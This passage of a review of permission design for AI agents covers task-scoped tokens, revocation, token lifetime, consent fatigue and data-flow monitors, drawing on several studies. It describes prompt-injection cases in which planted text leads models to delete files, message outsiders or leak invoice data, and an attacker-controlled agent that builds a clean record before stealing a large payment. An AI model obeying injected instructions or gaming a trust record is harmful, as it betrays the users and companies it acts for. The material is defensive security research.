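The fixed ceiling is there because an agent can produce much of the evidence in its own favour. Suppose the company lets the finance agent release payments of up to $500 and raises the limit to $5,000 after 200 correct payments. An agent under an attacker's control could pay 200 small invoices correctly and then send $5,000 to a thief. So even at the start, the only limit the company could guarantee against an attacker was $5,000. Starting at $500 may still be sensible, because it limits the size of honest mistakes. Zhang and Zhang therefore treat earned trust as a way to improve reliability and the ceiling as the security limit. To guarantee a limit below $5,000, the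 company would have to make the increase depend on something the agent can't produce, such as an outside audit or a manager's signature.

Earned trust can also cause permissions to accumulate. A good record doesn't disappear, so the active permissions tend to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps or since the last change of phase. This reduces the permissions the agent typically holds, but not the worst case, because the agent can earn a removed permission back in the same way.

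*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes revoking an agent's permissions based on its record. If the agent's reputation score drops suddenly or monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour, the system immediately cancels its tokens and any it has passed to other agents. The problem of agents producing the evidence used to judge them is less serious here, though an agent with a good record could still misuse its permissions before its score fell.

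Zhang and Zhang present a formal argument but no measurements. Their guarantee requires a monitor that observes every protected action and that the agent can't alter. Somebody also has to list the acceptable changes, which may be difficult for an agent that saves new memories after each task. If every change suspended its permissions, an agent that does 40 tasks a day could need 40 new approvals. But exempting all memory changes would let the agent keep its permissions after an attacker saved an instruction in its memory.

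### A change in the conditions

An agent's permissions may also need to change even when the agent doesn't. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that passed its tests in normal market conditions. If the market then becomes far more volatile, the test results are still genuine, but they no longer apply. The system might respond by lowering the agent's trading limit, requiring a person to approve each order, or allowing the agent only to make recommendations.

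In this design, the system works out the agent's authority again after every relevant change, from the evidence that applies now:

current authority = F(ceiling, present conditions, applicable evidence, supported claims, policy)

The result can never exceed the ceiling. The same rule applies when an agent learns a new skill or receives a new model. It doesn't keep its earlier authority just because it has the same name and credentials. Zhang and Zhang ask whether an existing grant survives a change, whereas Shajari recalculates the authority and then cancels any action approved under an outdated version.

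Each version of the agent's authority has a number, called an epoch. Suppose the system approves an order in epoch 41 and queues it. Before the order reaches the broker, the market changes and the system lowers the agent's limit, which starts epoch 42. The program that sends orders then rejects this one because it has the old number, without anyone editing a policy or revoking a token. The agent has to apply again under the new limit.

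In Shajari's tests with a simulated broker, a prototype refused out-of-date orders before they reached the broker. The tests covered only trading and didn't examine what happens if the authority changes while a real broker is processing an order. The system also has to detect that conditions have changed. The hardest choice is how much authority a given test result justifies, which Shajari leaves to each company's policy.

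### One task under four rules

Suppose the agent normally finishes task 3108 at 9.04. The four rules would respond differently if something went wrong.

| Event | Expiry at 9.15 | End of subtask | Check at the moment of action | Check for changes in the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An injection asks for a second edit at 9.10 | Allows it | Refuses it | Refuses it, if the approval was for the earlier version of the record | Allows it |
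| The database is slow and the edit is ready at 9.16 | Blocks legitimate work | Allows the work | Allows the work | Allows the work |
| The manager withdraws the approval at 9.02 | Allows the edit | Refuses it, if the monitor gets the news in time | Refuses it | Allows it |
| An injection changes the account number at 9.02 | Allows it | Allows it | Refuses it | Allows it |
| The company switches to an untested model at 9.02 | Allows the edit | Allows it | Allows it, unless the approval depends on the model | Suspends the permission |

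The check at the moment of action does best, but the supplier database has to run it, and a company can't always add a check to another firm's service. Expiry does worst, but it works when every other signal fails. If the task system crashes at 9.03 and never reports that the task has ended, the token still stops working at 9.15. A company that uses the other rules can therefore keep expiry as a backstop and choose a longer lifetime, such as 30 minutes, that rarely interrupts anyone.

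### Work already under way

Ending a permission doesn't necessarily stop what the agent has started. Suppose the finance agent tells the bank on Thursday to make a payment on Friday. On Thursday evening, the manager revokes the agent's token and shuts down its program. The bank has already accepted the instruction and may not check the token again, so it could still pay on Friday.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list places where authority can survive this way, including queues, scheduled jobs, reservations and tokens passed to other agents. They point out that a service that confirms a cancellation under MCP may only have accepted the request.

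The protocol first stops anyone from issuing new permissions under the old approval. Each service involved then puts up a "fence", a check that refuses any further action that depends on that approval. Finally, the system accounts for every message in transit between services. It reports the old authority as ended, not ended, or unknown, and never treats a missing reply as success. Work that also has a separate, valid approval can continue.

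In a small set of tests without real services, a scheduled action still went through after either a cancellation or a ban on new permissions alone. The action failed when the services also had fences. A bank that offers no fence, status check or final receipt can't support this approach, so the company would have to record the action's result as unknown.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains that what revoking a permission can prevent depends on how far the action has gone. If the agent has only drafted a payment, revoking its token is enough to stop it. Once the bank has the instruction, the company needs the bank's help to stop the payment. If the agent has emailed confidential prices to the wrong supplier, changing its permissions can't undo the disclosure. Until the company knows the outcome of a request, it should keep a record of the request and of the authorization under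 which the agent sent it.

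## Do task-scoped tokens prevent harm, and what do they cost?

A narrow token should limit the damage that a deceived agent can do, but this is hard to test fairly because language models choose their actions partly at random. If a model happens to delete a file in the run with the broad token and only reads it in the run with the narrow one, the narrow token will seem more protective than it is. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, avoided this problem by recording each of the model's requests once and submitting the identical request with different tokens, a method called paired replay.

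### One request, four kinds of access

The experiment had 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. In one, a user asks for a summary of report.txt and says not to change any file. A run goes as follows:

1. The model sees the task and the available tools, and asks to read the document.
2. The document comes back with an injected instruction to delete report.txt.
3. The model chooses its next action, and the software records it.
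4. The test service returns to the same starting state each time and receives that request under each of four access conditions.
5. If the service refuses, the model gets one more turn.

Hagverdiyev tested five small open models under four conditions, with ten runs of each scenario. In the first condition, a broad token allowed any action on any resource. In the second, a scoped token listed the actions and resources the task needed. The third added DPoP to the scoped token, so the sender also had to prove it held a private key. The last used the same limits, but a separate program called Open Policy Agent decided whether to allow each action.

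| Model | Requests outside the task | Harmful actions with the broad token | Share of valid decisions | Harmful actions with each scoped condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 0 |

The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and 1,649 of them succeeded with the broad token. The other 405 failed because of ordinary errors, such as naming a calendar that didn't exist.

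The zeros follow from the design, because a harmful action was defined as one outside the task's list and the service refused anything outside that list. Hagverdiyev says so, and presents the experiment as a way to separate what a model tries to do from what the service lets it do. The 1,649 figure is more informative because it shows how much there was to prevent.

The scoped conditions also refused none of the 2,463 legitimate requests that followed the injections. But people had written those scopes in advance, and an automatic system can withhold permissions a task needs, as Noyan's classifier did in 21% of tasks.

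DPoP and Open Policy Agent did no better than the simple scoped token, since nobody stole a token in these scenarios. Requests were slower with Open Policy Agent, which ran as a separate program, at 14 to 24 milliseconds compared with about 2 for the others.

A scoped token doesn't stop the model from choosing a harmful action, but telling the model its limits might. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that no agent proposed a command outside its scope after being told what the task allowed. Those tasks were ordinary requests with no injected text, so the result doesn't show that a model would stay within its limits under attack. A company can do both, so that the token still restricts access if the model ignores the stated limits.

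### After a refusal

A refusal is less useful if the agent then gives up or tries something else harmful. No model carried out a harmful action on its extra turn. With the simple scoped token, models continued safely after between 54% (Mistral) and 100% (Qwen) of refusals. However, doing nothing also counted as safe, and Hagverdiyev didn't check the final answers, so a model that stopped without writing the summary would have counted as a success.

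A smaller test on AgentDojo did score the finished work. It used six banking and calendar tasks and one model, Llama 3.2 3B.

| Condition | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection, broad token | 11 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Injection, scoped token | 0 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| No injection, broad token | 0 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| No injection, scoped token | 0 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

The scoped token didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, but the model was so poor at these tasks that a moderate drop could easily have gone unnoticed. A third of the 96 runs ended when the model produced an invalid request. The injected text reached the model in only 15 of the 24 runs with the broad token and 17 of the 24 with the scoped one.

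Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, made no requests outside the task in 253 and 234 valid decisions, so the tokens had nothing to block. The benefit of a narrow token therefore depends heavily on the model that uses it. The injections were simple, though, and a more persuasive one might have led these models to make such requests.

All four conditions in the main experiment used tokens with an expiry time, and every attack came during the task, so a 90-day token with the same narrow scope would also have scored zero. The experiment is good evidence for limiting what a token covers, but it didn't test how long a token should last.

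### Changing only the lifetime

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of token lifetime. A small model, Qwen2 7B, had to read a message, draft a reply, send it to an approved recipient and archive the original. After the reply went out, a fake delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The model tried to send it every time.

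The researchers also replayed 12 fixed workflows without a model, and measured excess access in each. With A(t) for the permissions the agent can use and N(t) for those it needs, as before,

excess = the sum, over every step t, of the number of permissions in A(t) but not in N(t)

| Access rule | Average excess in the 12 workflows | Injected message sent |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, throughout | 117.3 | 3 of 3 |
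| Everything the task needs, throughout | 26 | 3 of 3 |
| Each permission added when needed, then kept | 13 | 3 of 3 |
| Each permission added when needed, then removed | 0 | 0 of 3 |

The last two rules grant permissions at the same moments and differ only in when those permissions end, so the difference in their results is due to permission lifetime alone. The model completed its legitimate steps under every rule.

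In the second row, a token that covered the whole task and expired with it still allowed the attack. The agent still had to archive the original message, so its permission to send was still active. In the replay, limiting access to the task removed a lot of access the agent never needed, but none of the permissions it had finished using.

Narrowing the token's scope might have worked as well as shortening its lifetime. The permission in this test allowed messages to anyone, whereas a token limited to the approved recipient would have blocked the message to the outsider, even if the token had lasted for months. Ending the permission would still matter if the injection asked for a second message to the approved recipient.

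This test used one workflow and one old model, and the three runs for each rule went the same way, so it shows only that lifetime can make the difference. The software that removed permissions was also given the exact requirements of each step. None of the 12 workflows needed the same permission twice, so the test could not show the problems caused by removing one too early. PORTICO, which used imperfect contracts, failed 11 of 42 cases on real projects.

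### Interrupted tasks and habitual approval

Short-lived tokens interrupt long tasks most often, and an interruption is worst halfway through a change. Suppose the finance agent has to update supplier 417's account number in both the supplier database and the payment system, and its token expires between the two updates. The two systems will hold different account numbers for the supplier until someone notices.

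If a person has to approve each new token, the interruptions also tire them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they do say no when a question seems worth their time.

Anthropic then had a research company run a study of 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An agent that asked for approval at each of 40 daily tasks would bring its user close to 50 prompts in one day.

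The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, stopping one dangerous command in seven makes the prompts a weak control, and the decline over a session would be expected if the testers had stopped reading them.

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that 80 involved actions users had set their agent to approve automatically, in some cases because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session.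 A system that prompts for consent too often can therefore leave an agent with more access than one that prompts less often.

### The token issuer

A thousand agents with one 90-day token each would need about 11 new tokens a day. With a new token for each of 40 daily tasks, they would need 40,000. If they worked around the clock and renewed every five minutes, they would need 288,000, or 3.3 a second. An ordinary web service can handle that, though each request also requires the issuer to check the task and the company's policy. (Hagverdiyev's timings leave out the issuing of tokens.)

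Lost reliability is probably a bigger drawback than added load. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that long-running work rely on a series of short grants, which a controller renews at intervals and logs. If that controller fails for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token stops, while agents with 90-day tokens keep working.

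The issuer is also an attractive target. A stolen task-scoped token gives a thief a few minutes of access to one record, but the issuer's signing key would let them create a valid token for any task, with any expiry date. Any authorization server has this risk, including one that issues 90-day tokens, so a company that adopts task-scoped tokens still has to protect the key.

### Asking once for everything

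Jia and Peng propose reducing the number of authorization prompts by requesting all of a workflow's scopes together. They would add a field to each tool's description that lists the scopes the tool needs. MCP has no standard field for this, so an agent often learns which scopes it lacks only when a service refuses its request. With the new field, the agent can plan its workflow, collect the scopes and ask the user once for each authorization server involved. Before asking, it removes duplicates and any scope that another already includes. If permission to edit documents covers reading them, for example, it asks only for permission to edit.

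This reduces both the number of prompts users see and the number of failures halfway through a task. It works only if the agent can predict its steps, and an agent told to do whatever Alice's email says can't predict them. Jia and Peng recommend grouping the scopes by step to help users understand a long request, and they suggest asking users to confirm the riskiest scopes separately.

An advantage of a combined request is that the finance manager sees on one screen that the agent will be able both to change bank details and to release payments, and can object. The disadvantage is that the agent then has both permissions on Monday, while it is still reading invoices from strangers.

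### Rules that people can reuse

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, propose a middle course. Their program, ConLeash, sits between an agent and its MCP tools and describes each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive and what the action does. When the user approves a call, ConLeash offers several versions of a lasting rule, such as "this file" or "this folder". A later call goes ahead without a prompt if

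source, destination, sensitivity and effects all fall within an approved rule

If a user lets an agent search a project's sales folder, the agent can search that folder again without a new prompt, but searching the user's home folder triggers one. Users can also prohibit actions in plain language, and later approvals don't override those prohibitions.

Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions in which 291 calls went beyond what the user had approved. Their program, ConLeash, caught 278 of them. An ordinary "always allow" setting caught none, and Claude Code's automated check caught only six, because it screens for commands that are dangerous in themselves. The researchers labelled the calls using their own definition of a boundary, which favours ConLeash, and many of the 291 may have been harmless.

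Sixteen people also tried ConLeash, 13 of whom said they normally used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. Rules from earlier approvals covered 41.9% of calls, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash to the ordinary prompts. It isn't fast yet. A language model takes 4.7 seconds to describe each call, unless the description has been prepared in advance, and checking the rules then takes 8 milliseconds.

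The main weakness for residual authority is that a rule can't include a time limit such as "for today", and by design it stays in force after the task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more precise matching makes old consent less dangerous but doesn't remove the time gap between consent and use.

A larger study casts doubt on whether user-written rules protect people. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, another saw only the actions a model had flagged, and the third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

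| Group | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked | Prompts for excessive actions that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved everything | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model flagged actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Wrote rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The rules themselves did little harm, since only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in the third group ran automatically. People had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they usually agreed. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that the agent was already under control.

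Yan's result is compatible with the ConLeash study because Yan's participants set rules for broad categories in advance, while ConLeash builds narrow rules from real requests. Yan also assigned the last participants to the rules group without randomising. But Li and colleagues mostly measured what people chose and preferred, and people can prefer fewer prompts without making better decisions.

### Comparing the three on the finance agent

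Suppose the finance agent repeats its four tasks every week for 12 weeks, a person approves every request, and all four tools use the same authorization server. The last column uses the measure of excess from *CreepScope*, with each day's task as one step.

| Approach | Prompts in 12 weeks | Permissions usable on Thursday | Permissions usable on Friday | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token for each task | 48 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
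| One request a week, dropping each scope after use | 12 | 1 | 0 | 72 |
| One request a week, dropping nothing | 12 | 4 | 4 | 144 |
| Reusable rules that cover any supplier | 4 | 4 | 4 | 138 |

In the second row, the agent has three unneeded permissions on Monday, two on Tuesday and one on Wednesday, for a total of six a week. Jia and Peng recommend this version. Under the MCP union rule, an agent that kept its old scopes would be in much the same position as the agent in the last row.

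Narrower rules would reduce the excess but bring back some of the prompts. If earlier rules covered 41.9% of the tasks, as they did for calls in the ConLeash study, the manager would see about 28 prompts. If each rule covered a single supplier and the agent dealt with a different supplier each time, the manager would see nearly 48.

The 48 prompts in the first row are a worst case. For task 3108, assigning the task counted as approval, because the task record already held everything the authorization server needed. A company whose work comes as well-defined tasks can therefore use narrow tokens with hardly any prompts. The other two approaches are more useful where people give their agents vague instructions.

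### Misuse of a permission the task needs

An agent can cause harm using only the permissions its task requires. In an early trial by Hagverdiyev, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice. The scope listed the action and the recipient, but not how many times the agent could pay. A single-use token would have prevented the second payment, and Thomas and Sandhu had already included a limit on uses in 1997.

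Other cases have no such simple fix. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An instruction injected into a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The task requires emailing a file to this auditor, so even the narrowest token has to allow the request. The request is wrong because of the file's contents, which depend on something the agent did several steps earlier.

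People easily miss ag
 requests that break the user's instructions. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject agents' requests, half of which broke those instructions. Some violations could be recognized from the request alone, while others required knowing the earlier steps.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Typical decision time |
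|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version shows the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and is about to go to the auditor. It did better than the log, but with 20 people in each group the difference could be chance. More information clearly helped, but each decision took twice as long, and a manager with 40 prompts a day may not be willing to take that time.

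The alternative is to let software follow the data. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that links every new file to all the material the agent used to make it:

origins of a new file ⊇ the union of the origins of everything that went into it

The link remains even if the agent copied nothing sensitive, so the monitor may sometimes be too strict. When the monitor could block actions as well as report them, it cut the share of harmful actions that went ahead from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, which also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The monitor also missed 13 of 120 violations, and a reviewer who relied on its summaries would have had no warning of them.
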